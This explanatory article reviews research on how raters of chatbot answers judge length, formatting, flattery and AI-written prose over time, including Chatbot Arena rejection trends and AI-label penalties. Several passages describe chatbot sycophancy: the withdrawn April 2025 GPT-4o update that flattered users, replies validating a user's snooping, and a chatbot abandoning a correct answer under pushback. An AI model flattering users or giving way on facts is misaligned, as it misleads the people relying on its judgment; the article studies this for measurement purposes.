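# How raters' tastes for chatbot style, length and flattery change over time

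## Who judges chatbot answers and how a taste is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers also collect human judgments of the answers and train the models on them. Raters, meaning anyone whose judgment of an answer is recorded, respond not only to accuracy but also to length, bold type, bulleted lists, a warm tone and praise for their questions. Raters today have read far more chatbot prose than raters had in 2023. They could also learn from a public scandal in April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users. It is hard to measure whether any of this has changed what raters reward, because a measured preference can change for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do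 with taste.

### Four kinds of rater

Paid annotators supply much of the data that developers train on. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a developer contracts with a data vendor, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and comparisons arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The annotator usually records a choice between two answers to the same prompt. In an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the annotator held a conversation with the model, read two candidate replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale. The even number of points ruled out ties, and the training step used only which answer won, ignoring how strongly the annotator preferred it. Because annotators follow instructions, their choices reflect the developer's idea of a good answer as well as their own.

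Arenas are public sites where volunteers vote between two anonymous models. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the best-known of these sites, describes how a visitor types any question, reads two answers and votes before learning which models wrote them. A model's reputation therefore cannot sway the vote. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, where voters may continue the conversation for several turns before choosing, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent. The data company Scale AI instead places comparisons inside ordinary chats. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a nudge to continue with the winning model, so the vote has a small practical consequence for the voter.

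Ordinary users can choose to rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, without seeing a second answer to compare it with. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before a release, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

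Study participants are the fourth group, and researchers control what they read. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, wrote replies at five levels of validation and had people rate them on a six-item scale of perceived sycophancy. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with participants' views with one that stayed neutral. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, so a difference between the two groups suggests an effect of agreement rather than style. Arena votes don't separate the two in this way, because voters read whatever the two models happen to write.

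For flattery, it also matters whether the rater is the person being flattered. Arena voters and people who press thumbs buttons judge replies to their own prompts, while an annotator may be judging replies to someone else's. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question in the field whether the person who writes the prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of rewarding sycophancy.

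All of these judgments can shape later models. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A modest preference among raters can pass into the chatbot this way. Lambert gives verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy as examples. Developers usually combine several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects the result. OpenAI believes that changes in the GPT-4o update, including a new signal based on thumbs data, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down. Raters' tastes also help shape the answers that raters read later.

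### Relative and absolute verdicts

Raters give a relative verdict when they pick the better of two answers, and an absolute verdict when they judge an answer against a standard they have in mind. Absolute verdicts include a score from 1 to 5, a thumbs-down, and an arena vote that both answers are bad. You can't tell from a scale's appearance which kind of verdict it records because, as Lambert points out, a five-point scale can grade a single answer or record how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another.

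Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express the distinction in a small model. A voter perceives the two answers as having qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has an acceptance threshold $r$, the quality an answer must reach to be good enough. If both qualities are below $r$, the voter rejects both answers. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. For example, if A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, a voter with a threshold of 5 chooses A, but the same voter says both are bad if the threshold rises to 7. A site that forced a choice would record a vote for A both times, so its data would not show the change.

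This is why relative verdicts should be steadier than absolute ones. A rater comparing two answers side by side doesn't need to remember a standard, so a drifting standard should have little effect on the choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is incomplete. With a higher threshold, fewer comparisons produce a winner, and the stronger model's share of the remaining wins stays the same only if the comparisons that drop out resemble those that stay. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether a voter's threshold has risen or the voter is reading more closely and noticing more flaws. And relative verdicts, unlike absolute ones, don't reveal when the winning answer is itself poor.

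Suppose a rater once gave a flattering answer 6 out of 10 and a plain one 5, and now gives them 5 and 4. Both scores have fallen by a point, but the rater's preference for flattery has not changed.

### What a style coefficient says

Arenas turn millions of relative verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that assigns each contestant a single strength. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style. They counted each answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), its headers, its bold passages and its lists. The extended model reads

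$$\operatorname{logit} P(A \text{ wins}) = b_A - b_B + \sum_f g_f \, \Delta_f$$

The odds of a win are its probability divided by the probability of a loss, and the logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. The terms $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the strengths of the two models. For each feature $f$, $\Delta_f$ measures how much more of it A's answer has than B's. The style coefficient $g_f$ measures how much the odds of winning change with that feature after the regression has allowed for which models were competing. For example, if the best model on the site also writes the longest answers, its general tendency to win is counted in its $b$ rather than in the coefficient for length.

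Coefficients usually appear as a percentage change in odds, which sounds larger than the resulting change in win rate. If two models are equally strong and one answer has one more unit of bold text, where $g = 0.182$, the bolder answer's odds of winning rise by 20%, because $e^{0.182}$ is about 1.2. Its odds go from even to 1.2 to 1, so it wins 1.2/2.2 of the votes, or about 54.5%. If it would otherwise have won 70% of the time, the same 20% increase in odds raises its win rate to about 73.7%. On the scale that arenas use to publish ratings, where a gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, a 20% increase in odds equals about 32 points.

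Researchers define a "unit" differently, which can make comparisons across years misleading. Li and colleagues divided the difference between two answers by their sum, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as a tiny gap (about 0.02) and 20 against 40 as a large one (about 0.33). Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference, expressed in standard deviations, and warn that their figures are not numerically comparable with the earlier ones. Even applying the same method at two dates can mislead. If models come to format their answers more alike, one standard deviation represents fewer bold phrases, so the coefficient shrinks even though voters react to each phrase just as before. Estimates also depend on which other features the regression includes. In the French data, the estimate for bold text falls from 20.4% to 11.0% once length and language are added.

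A style coefficient may partly reflect the quality of answers as well as voters' taste for style. Li and colleagues stress that their analysis is observational. Longer answers may win because they are better, for instance when setting out the reasoning on a hard problem makes an answer both longer and better. The regression cannot separate a preference for such content from a preference for length itself.

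LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emoji and a five-step rating of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. These measures come closer to capturing warmth, but not flattery, because a cheerful recipe and a compliment to the user can get the same sentiment rating.

### Praise, validation and giving way

In writing about AI, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. The word covers several behaviors, and a rater might feel quite differently about each.

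Overt praise is an explicit compliment to the user, the question or the work, such as "That is a brilliant insight." Validation sides with the user's beliefs or actions, with or without a compliment. For example, a man admits to reading his partner's private messages, and the chatbot replies that anyone would have done the same. Cheng (2025) argues that such unwarranted affirmation can let people act on a selective reading of events, whatever the consequences. A chatbot gives way under challenge if, for example, it correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then apologizes and switches to Sydney when the user objects.

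A chatbot can disagree with a user while praising them lavishly, or agree without praising them at all, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues point out in *Sycophantic Praise* (2026). Researchers also define sycophantic praise differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts any exaggerated compliment to the user, whether or not the user was right. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only praise that exceeds what is warranted by the quality of the contribution and the ability expected of the person. By their definition, congratulating an engineer on a simple sum would count as sycophantic, though congratulating a five-year-old on it would not.

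People differ on when praise becomes excessive. Two of the researchers labeled the praise in 1,000 replies as warranted or excessive and agreed at 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experienced schoolteachers, given only the definition of praise, agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. Calling praise excessive is an absolute judgment, and the standard behind it could drift over time, as any other standard could.

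In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with openly siding with a user's error on checkable questions, while only 12 dealt with explicit praise of the user's abilities, character or work. Because "sycophancy" covers such different behaviors, tests of it can disagree about the same model. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which focuses on validation in personal advice.

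Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, who rated behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, compared with 0.21 for language that merely conveys deference. About three quarters of the experts agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, but their opinion, though informed, can't replace asking users directly.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), an instrument for human raters, began with nine candidate facets. Ye and colleagues report that perceived sycophancy came down to three factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) and that users disapprove of them to different degrees. A single sycophancy score could therefore stay the same over three years while raters came to like one factor less and another more.

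### Why a measurement can differ between two dates

Imagine that raters chose the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time in 2023 and 50% of the time in 2026. Any of the following could produce the drop:

- Taste change: an annotator who chose the reply opening with "Great question!" in 2023 rejects it in 2026, in the same pair of answers.
- Pool change: hobbyists who enjoy a chatty reply cast most of the early votes, and office workers in a hurry cast most of the later ones.
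- Changed answers: the developer updates the model behind an unchanged product name, and its compliments become cruder.
- A changed question or interface: the site adds a "both are bad" button, and people who used to pick the less irritating answer now press that.

Only the first is a shift in taste. In the other three, every rater's likes and dislikes could be unchanged.

Chatbot Arena's voting page has changed over time. It added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, and Chen and colleagues counted 56 changes to the page's code between May 2023 and August 2024, eleven of them substantial. Models can change too, so they set aside 23 of the 129 models in that period because the model behind the name could have changed. The rest were frozen models, which stay the same, so people can judge them at different dates. The questions can still change. Visitors may bring harder problems as they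 learn what chatbots can do, and a frozen model will then give worse answers even if neither the model nor the voters' tastes have changed.

The cleanest way to measure how tastes change would be to have the same people judge the same saved pairs of answers, through the same interface, some years apart. Chatbot Arena's public log falls short of this because it identifies each voter by a scrambled code derived from a network address. Several people in one office can therefore look like one voter, and someone who votes from both home and work can look like two.

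## Harsher verdicts on answers that have not changed

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse since they first tried it. O'Reilly's *The AI Blues* suggested that the users may have become pickier instead. Everyday complaints can't show whether this is true, because models and questions change too, so Chen and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena votes in which both models were frozen. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters rejected both answers from the same pair of models more and more often. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

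Each voter typed a new question and read new answers, so the study tracks verdicts on unchanged models rather than on unchanged answers.

### Comparing each pair of models with itself

LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site at the time, published a log of about 1.8 million votes. Each entry gives the two models, the vote, the time, a scrambled voter code, the language of the question and the length of the answers. Chen and colleagues kept the 1,260,967 votes that compared two frozen models, covering 2,231 pairs. Some of these models are dated versions that the developer promises not to change, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0314. Others are open-weight models, published as files that anyone can download and run.

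The share of rejections across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. It should have fallen, because the models improved a lot over the same months. A random model from the August 2024 battles would score about 78% against a random one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

To hold the models constant, Chen and colleagues estimated

$$\text{BothBad}_i = \alpha_p + \beta \cdot \text{Months}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

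BothBad is 1 if vote $i$ rejects both answers and 0 otherwise, and Months is the number of months since 1 May 2023. Each pair of models $p$ has its own constant $\alpha_p$, which is high for two weak models and low for two strong ones. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else about the vote. The coefficient $\beta$ is the monthly change in the rejection rate within a pair. When two excellent new models join the site, they lower the overall rejection rate, but their arrival alone doesn't affect $\beta$.

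In the threshold model, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches the voter's standard, that is, when $\max(q_A, q_B) < r$. A positive $\beta$ could therefore come from a higher standard or from closer reading, and Chen and colleagues call a voter pickier in either case. But it could also come from worse answers, for example if people asked harder questions or the company running a model changed its settings. Chen and colleagues devote much of the study to trying to rule out worse answers as the explanation.

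### More rejections, but a steady ranking

Within the same pair, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for events that affect every vote in a given week, runs from about 1.4 to 2.1 points. The rise was similar for weak, middling and strong pairs. For 2024 alone, the estimate is 1.91 points a month.

Most of this evidence comes from short records. 92% of the votes date from 2024, and half of all votes concern pairs judged over roughly two months or less. The regression combines many overlapping pairs into one trend. From it, Chen and colleagues estimate a rise of about 21 points a year, or 1.75 a month, which looks too steep for the period as a whole. In their month-by-month estimates, rejections were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. Among pairs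 with records of at least six months, rejections rose by 1.10 points a month.

Fourteen pairs of models can be checked more simply, without a regression, because each received at least 50 votes between May and October 2023 and at least 50 more between February and August 2024. The share of rejections rose in all fourteen, and the combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The group includes small open-weight models as well as gpt-4-0613 against claude-2.0, one of the strongest pairs of 2023. The sample is small and some models appear in more than one pair, but it would be odd for all fourteen to move the same way by chance.

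The additional rejections replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed level. Suppose, in round numbers, that 100 votes on a pair in January 2024 included 10 rejections, 19 ties and 71 wins, 47 of them for the stronger model. At the estimated rates, 100 votes in mid-August would include 24 rejections, 19 ties and 57 wins, 38 of them for the stronger model, so its share of the wins would remain about two thirds.

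The estimated change in the stronger model's share in 2024 is 0.00 points a month, and the 95% interval allows a move of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the seven and a half months of data. If voters had simply become careless, their choices would have become more random and that share would have moved towards 50%. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* (2026), a Polish newspaper report on the study, wrongly stated that people had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

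The ranking was less steady in 2023. In the first months of the data, the stronger model's share fell to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed 4 to 6 points below. Few people voted in those early months, and they compared only a few models, so the fall may mean little. The evidence that relative verdicts held steady therefore comes mainly from 2024.

### Harder questions, changed settings and a changed website

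The most obvious rival explanation is that the questions got harder. To measure difficulty, Chen and colleagues used seven tags in the log, which mark whether a question calls for qualities such as domain knowledge, problem-solving or creativity. LMSYS had one language model apply these tags to every question, old and new, using the same written criteria. This consistency is important because a different model may label questions differently. When the site's operators later changed the model that sorted questions into categories, the share in the "instruction following" category dropped, and LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) attributes most of the drop to the new model's stricter labels.

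Controlling for the tags, the language, and the presence of code or mathematics reduces the monthly rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.63 points. The rise also appears in each of the seven most common languages. On easy English questions without follow-ups, where difficulty can change least, the rise is 1.30 points a month.

These controls describe a question only roughly. Along with the length of the question and whether the conversation continued, they explain about 2% of the variation in votes within a pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features of the questions would have to distort the trend 36 times as strongly as the measured ones to account for all of it. But that figure holds only if even a complete description would explain less than 3% of the variation. If it could explain 10%, the multiple drops to 2.7. Visitors may, for instance, have learned which trick questions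 defeat chatbots, and a tagging system can label a trick question as easy. Among the questions that the log marks as asked by many people, the trend is almost identical, at 1.61 points a month, but there are too few such votes to exclude a trend of zero.

The second rival explanation is that companies changed how they ran the models. A frozen model can produce different answers if a company rewrites its hidden instructions or limits the length of its replies. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues tracked the answer lengths of 40 frozen models. Only eight passed their test for stable length. The answers of llama-3-70b-instruct, for example, grew by 5.9% a month even after allowing for the length and language of the questions. Rejections still rose in comparisons where both models had stable answer lengths.

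| Votes included | Average share of "both are bad" | Monthly rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 17.1% | 1.71 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 14.7% | 1.30 |
| Two dated OpenAI or Anthropic models | 13.0% | 1.41 |
| Two open-weight models | 23.2% | 2.12 |
| Two models with stable answer lengths | 11.9% | 1.16 |
| Pairs with records of at least six months | 12.4% | 1.10 |

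In every row the monthly rise is roughly a tenth of the average share, so rows with a lower share of rejections also had smaller rises. Those smaller rises therefore don't necessarily mean that the controls removed part of the effect. The similar proportion across rows also makes it unlikely that one company's changes to its models produced the trend. However, a change in length is only an indirect sign that a model has changed, because a model could become blander or more hesitant without writing more or less.

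Changes to the voting page are harder to rule out. A redesign that made the "both are bad" button more prominent would produce more rejections overnight. Chen and colleagues looked for sudden shifts around the eleven largest changes to the page's code. The shifts averaged 1.6 points in either direction, the same as at 36 dates when nothing major had changed, and the only two that were statistically significant were falls. To exclude any such shifts, they also measured the trend only within the periods between changes. Rejections rose by 2.61 points a month between the eleven large changes and by 1.03 between all 56, and the gap between these estimates leaves the true size of the rise uncertain. The dates used are also those when programmers changed the public code, and the site may have adopted some changes later.

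On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, rejections jumped by more than 8 points and daily traffic rose by almost a third. A new top-rated ChatGPT model reached the site at the same time, but the cause of the jump is unclear. Without that final week, rejections rise by 1.56 points a month overall.

### Regular voters and newcomers

Ratings of an unchanged product often fall because different people rate it. For example, enthusiasts buy a new gadget first and like it, and the more doubtful customers who follow give it lower scores. The pool of raters on Chatbot Arena could also have changed in this way.

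The rise also appears when each voter is compared only with themselves, so a change in who votes cannot fully explain it. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for 24,508 voter codes with votes at least a month apart, which are 6% of the codes but account for 29% of the votes. Rejections within the same code rose by 1.90 points a month, slightly faster than in the data as a whole. Part of this could come from practice, since people who vote often may learn to spot mistakes, but adjusting for how many votes someone had already cast only lowers the figure to 1.50 points a month.

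A still closer comparison uses people who judged the same two models more than a month apart. For example, a voter might compare gpt-4-0613 with claude-2.1 in December and unknowingly get the same pair again in February. Within the 3,437 such combinations of voter and model pair, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.6. These voters could have asked harder questions the second time, but adjusting for the measured content of the questions hardly changes the rise (2.24 points a month).

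First votes became harsher too. A voter code's first vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that the code first appeared. By August 2024, the difference from May 2023 was 11.6 points. Chen and colleagues argue that newcomers brought their standards with them, since they had no record of voting on the site but could have used better chatbots elsewhere.

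This result is less conclusive than the rise among regular voters. People who discovered the site in 2024 may have been stricter all along, which would again be pool change. Because the codes follow network addresses, some apparent newcomers were probably regulars on a new connection. Likewise, in the comparisons within codes, a "voter" who becomes harsher may be a lenient person followed by a strict colleague at the same address. Such replacements seem unlikely to run in the same direction across thousands of addresses, but the log cannot rule this out. Pool change may well have contributed to the overall rise, but the rise within codes is hard to explain by pool change alone.

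### Why standards might rise

Chen and colleagues explain the trend with adaptation-level theory, which the American psychologist Harry Helson developed from experiments on vision. He noticed that whether an object looked colorless under light of a single color depended on its background. More generally, the theory holds that people judge anything they perceive against a reference level, which blends everything of the kind they have experienced and shifts as their experience changes. A medium box feels light to someone who has lifted heavy boxes all morning, but heavy to someone who has been sorting envelopes.

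For chatbots, this means that a better model makes every other model look worse, even one that has not changed. In the usual theory of customer satisfaction, people instead judge a product against what they expect of that particular product, often because they have used it before. Arena voters don't know which models they are judging, so they can hardly judge each one against what they expect of it. A general standard for chatbot answers fits their situation better. It would also explain why the site's overall share of rejections ended about where it began. This resembles the "hedonic treadmill" in psychology, in which people grow richer, come to expect more and end up no happier.

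If voters judge answers against those they have already seen, a single strong answer might be enough to make them harsher. Chen and colleagues could test this because the site chose the models, so voters couldn't control how good their previous pair was. Across 916,214 votes, the strength of the better model in the previous battle had no detectable effect on the next verdict. When Chen and colleagues compared verdicts by the same voter, those that followed a strong model were very slightly milder.

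A slow-moving average could produce both the null result for one battle and the clear rise over a year. Suppose someone has read 200 chatbot answers worth 5 out of 10 each, and their standard is the average of everything they have read. One answer worth 8 raises the standard to only 5.01, a change too small to detect in the next vote. After a hundred answers worth 8, the standard reaches 6, and answers that once seemed acceptable begin to fail.

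The null result is weaker evidence for the theory than this may suggest. It counts against a quick contrast between one answer and the next, but the previous battle would also have no effect on a voter whose questions were getting harder, or for whom the novelty of chatbots was wearing off. The log does not record which chatbots people used elsewhere. The average strength of the models on the site also rose in almost a straight line (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well.

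### Using frozen models to correct for the drift

Chen and colleagues examined the eighteen frozen models on the site that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Rejections rose significantly in battles involving seventeen of them, and rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across all eighteen. Anyone who tracked a single frozen model would probably have concluded that it was getting worse.

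Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each model's apparent decline from battles in which it took no part. For example, if rejections rise from 12% in January to 19% in June in one model's battles, and by 6 points over the same months in battles between other frozen models, the first model's own decline is only 1 point. The correction is calculated for each month, and the model's own record cannot influence it. After this adjustment, which they call re-anchoring, the average rise in rejections shrank from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

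The drift was therefore largely common to all the models. This is further evidence against separate changes by the companies that run them, since such changes would be unlikely to match so closely. But it doesn't show that the voters changed. Harder questions across the site, or a new page layout that encouraged rejections, would also lower all the models' results together, and the correction would remove that effect too. The evidence that voters themselves changed comes from the comparisons within voter codes.

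The correction is useful whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues recommend that arenas keep some frozen models in circulation and publish corrected rejection rates beside the raw ones. The raw rates still matter because people may now need more from a chatbot. For a stricter reference, a site could save complete questions and answers and show them again later. This method would also suit flattering answers. Developers who train on absolute verdicts face a similar problem if they pool labels from different years, because the same answer may count as acceptable in one batch and unacceptable in another.

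Arenas already anchor their rankings to keep the scale in place from month to month. LMArena, for example, fixes the score of one old model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1,114 and expresses all other scores relative to it. This anchor doesn't show whether voters find any of the answers good enough.

### After August 2024

Rejections have since become rarer among the best models. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) used data from the same arena but counted only battles between the top 25 models. Voters rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of these battles before there were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period he covered.

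This is consistent with rising standards, because the top 25 models in 2026 are far better than those of 2024, and rejections fall whenever models improve faster than standards rise. Standards may have kept rising, but more slowly than the models improved, or they may have levelled off. Gostev cautions that users' questions and expectations have both changed. Researchers would need votes on frozen pairs from the later years to find out whether standards kept rising.

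Changes to the site complicate that comparison. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. According to LMArena, two new models then receive the previous winner's answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in its 2025 data come from these later rounds, where a "both are bad" vote may partly reflect how well the models continue from another model's answer.

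### What a rejection leaves out

A voter who presses "both are bad" gives no reason, so the log entry is the same whether the two answers were wrong, were dull or opened with gushing compliments. Because the log holds no text, Chen and colleagues could not count compliments, stock phrases or hedges, or check whether these bothered voters more in 2024 than in 2023. Their evidence supports a rising general standard, but it does not show a growing dislike of AI style or flattery.

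The steady ranking does not show that tastes in style stayed the same, either. If voters had grown tired of compliments during 2024, a model that often gives them would have lost votes in all its battles. The stronger model's share of wins would have fallen in pairs where the flattering model was the stronger one and risen in pairs where it was the weaker. Across hundreds of pairs, these changes could cancel out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure can hide such opposite movements.

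The data also end eight months before the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, so they cannot show how raters reacted to it. LMArena has released 140,000 later conversations, with full text and votes, from 17 April to 25 July 2025, which includes the days when the flattering update was live. Researchers could search these for compliments, but three months is too short to reveal slow adaptation.

Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give some people stronger chatbots and others weaker ones for similar tasks, then ask both groups to judge the same saved pairs of answers. Each person would choose the better answer and separately mark whether each one was acceptable, then repeat both judgments some time later. If some of the saved answers had known flaws, researchers could also tell whether people had raised their standards or become better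 at noticing flaws.

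## Recognizing chatbot prose and marking it down

Chatbot Arena's votes can't show whether voters grew tired of the way chatbots write. A reader might, for example, notice a telltale word or phrase, conclude that a machine wrote the text, and rate it lower for that reason. Someone who admired the phrase "a vibrant testament to human creativity" in 2023 might dislike it after reading a thousand chatbot answers.

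Recognizing AI text can change ratings over the years only if people get better at it as they read more AI text, and if recognizing it lowers their ratings. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, with different people and different texts.

### Frequent users are better at spotting AI text

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to label articles as human or AI, state how confident they were and explain each decision. The human articles were nonfiction pieces of under 1,000 words from publications such as Scientific American and the New York Times. For each one, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title and roughly the same length. The annotators read the articles in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs, and nobody told them whether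 their labels were right.

GPT-4o wrote half of the first batch of 60 articles, and humans wrote the rest. Four of the annotators either never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They labeled 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. Their average confidence was still 4.03 out of 5. The other five annotators, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and only about 4% of the human ones.

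The frequent users looked for particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The infrequent users took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

The frequent users then judged four more batches, including articles by Claude, paraphrased articles, and articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, but individual annotators were less reliable. One, who relied heavily on typical AI words, caught 80% of Claude's articles but wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Another, who trusted signs of informality, caught 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to sound human. Signs learned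 from one model may therefore not help raters recognize another. The models in this experiment all date from 2024, and current ones may write differently.

The frequent users probably learned these tells by reading chatbot text, since it is hard to know that a word is overused without having seen it often. But the experiment doesn't prove this, because nobody tested the same annotators before and after they became frequent users. Russell and colleagues first tested five people, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly, and then looked for four more with similar backgrounds. People who write and edit a lot may be closer readers to begin with.

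Ordinary raters can be much worse at recognizing chatbot prose. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, which of two texts a person had written. The workers were wrong 49.9% of the time about introductions to Wikipedia articles, 43.1% about news summaries and 50.1% about persuasive paragraphs. These texts averaged between 36 and 256 words, which gave readers less evidence than a full article would.

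### Labels change ratings of identical text

Researchers label each text as written by a human or an AI so they can study the penalty without relying on readers to spot AI. Some readers see the correct labels, and others see the same texts with the labels swapped. If readers judged only the writing, the labels would make no difference.

Zhu and colleagues did this with the three kinds of text above and collected 16,200 judgments. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used literary passages, taking the human texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own versions in thirty of these styles, and 556 people chose which of two passages matched the style better. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the AI text.

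| Text | No label | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Difference between swapped and correct, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 33.2 |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0 | 39.2 | 76.5 | 37.3 |
| Persuasive paragraphs (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1 | 36.3 | 68.4 | 32.1 |
| Literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |

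In every row, people slightly favored the AI text when they didn't know who wrote it, and labeling either text as human-written made them favor it more. Zhu and colleagues put the preference for text labeled as human at over 30%, but that is a relative change. Correct labels raised the human text's share of the choices by 15 to 16 percentage points.

Some of the effect in the literary experiment may be due to prestige, since one label named Queneau, a celebrated author, and the other named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin later tried the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on language models acting as judges. The models' bias persisted. With the original labels, it had been 34.3 points, well over twice that of the human participants.

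These are all relative verdicts. The largest set of absolute verdicts comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, in which Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans report sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated a poem or story that they believed came from a person, an AI model or the two together. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the team changed only what participants believed about the writing. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers believed AI was involved, equivalent to a drop from 5.0 to about 4.7.

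*The authenticity penalty*, a trade magazine's account of the research, adds that the drop was statistically significant in fourteen of the sixteen experiments. The average effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one reader who believed a person wrote the text and another who believed AI was involved, the first would give the higher rating only about 57% of the time. Readers penalized a collaboration between a person and an AI about as much as a text by AI alone, even when the text was an award-winning story by a human author.

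To find out why, the researchers also had readers in eight of the experiments rate how authentic the writing seemed. The AI label lowered evaluations by 0.327 points in total, and lower authenticity ratings statistically accounted for 0.292 of those points. This fits the idea that readers value a poem about grief less if nobody grieved. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a reader who has already decided to dislike a poem may also call it inauthentic.

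*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label. Readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 when they were labeled as human-written, 4.52 when labeled as AI-written and 4.37 with no label, and none of these differences was statistically reliable. But the analysis covered only about 250 readers, split into three groups. A study of that size would probably miss an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, so the result doesn't contradict the larger set of experiments.

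### Whether the penalty has changed

None of these experiments tracked the penalty by giving the same texts to comparable readers several years apart. *The authenticity penalty*, by Raj and his co-authors, comes closest. It reports that the effect stayed consistent in data collected from March 2023 to June 2024. However, the stories and instructions varied between the experiments, and the data end before chatbot prose became as common as it is now. The University of Michigan calls it an open question whether the penalty will persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing spreads.

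Comparisons between the separate studies reveal little about how the penalty for AI labels has changed over time, because the studies used different texts, tasks, labels and participants. In *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early report from the same team, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that disclosing AI had no meaningful effect on ratings of creative or descriptive writing, although it did lower ratings of emotional poetry. Comparing that result with the later experiments makes the penalty seem to grow. Zhu and colleagues, who generated their AI texts in August 2024, found that swapping the labels moved choices by more than 30 points, while Haverals and Martin found 13.7 points in an experiment that ended in June 2025. Comparing those two results makes the penalty seem to shrink by more than half.

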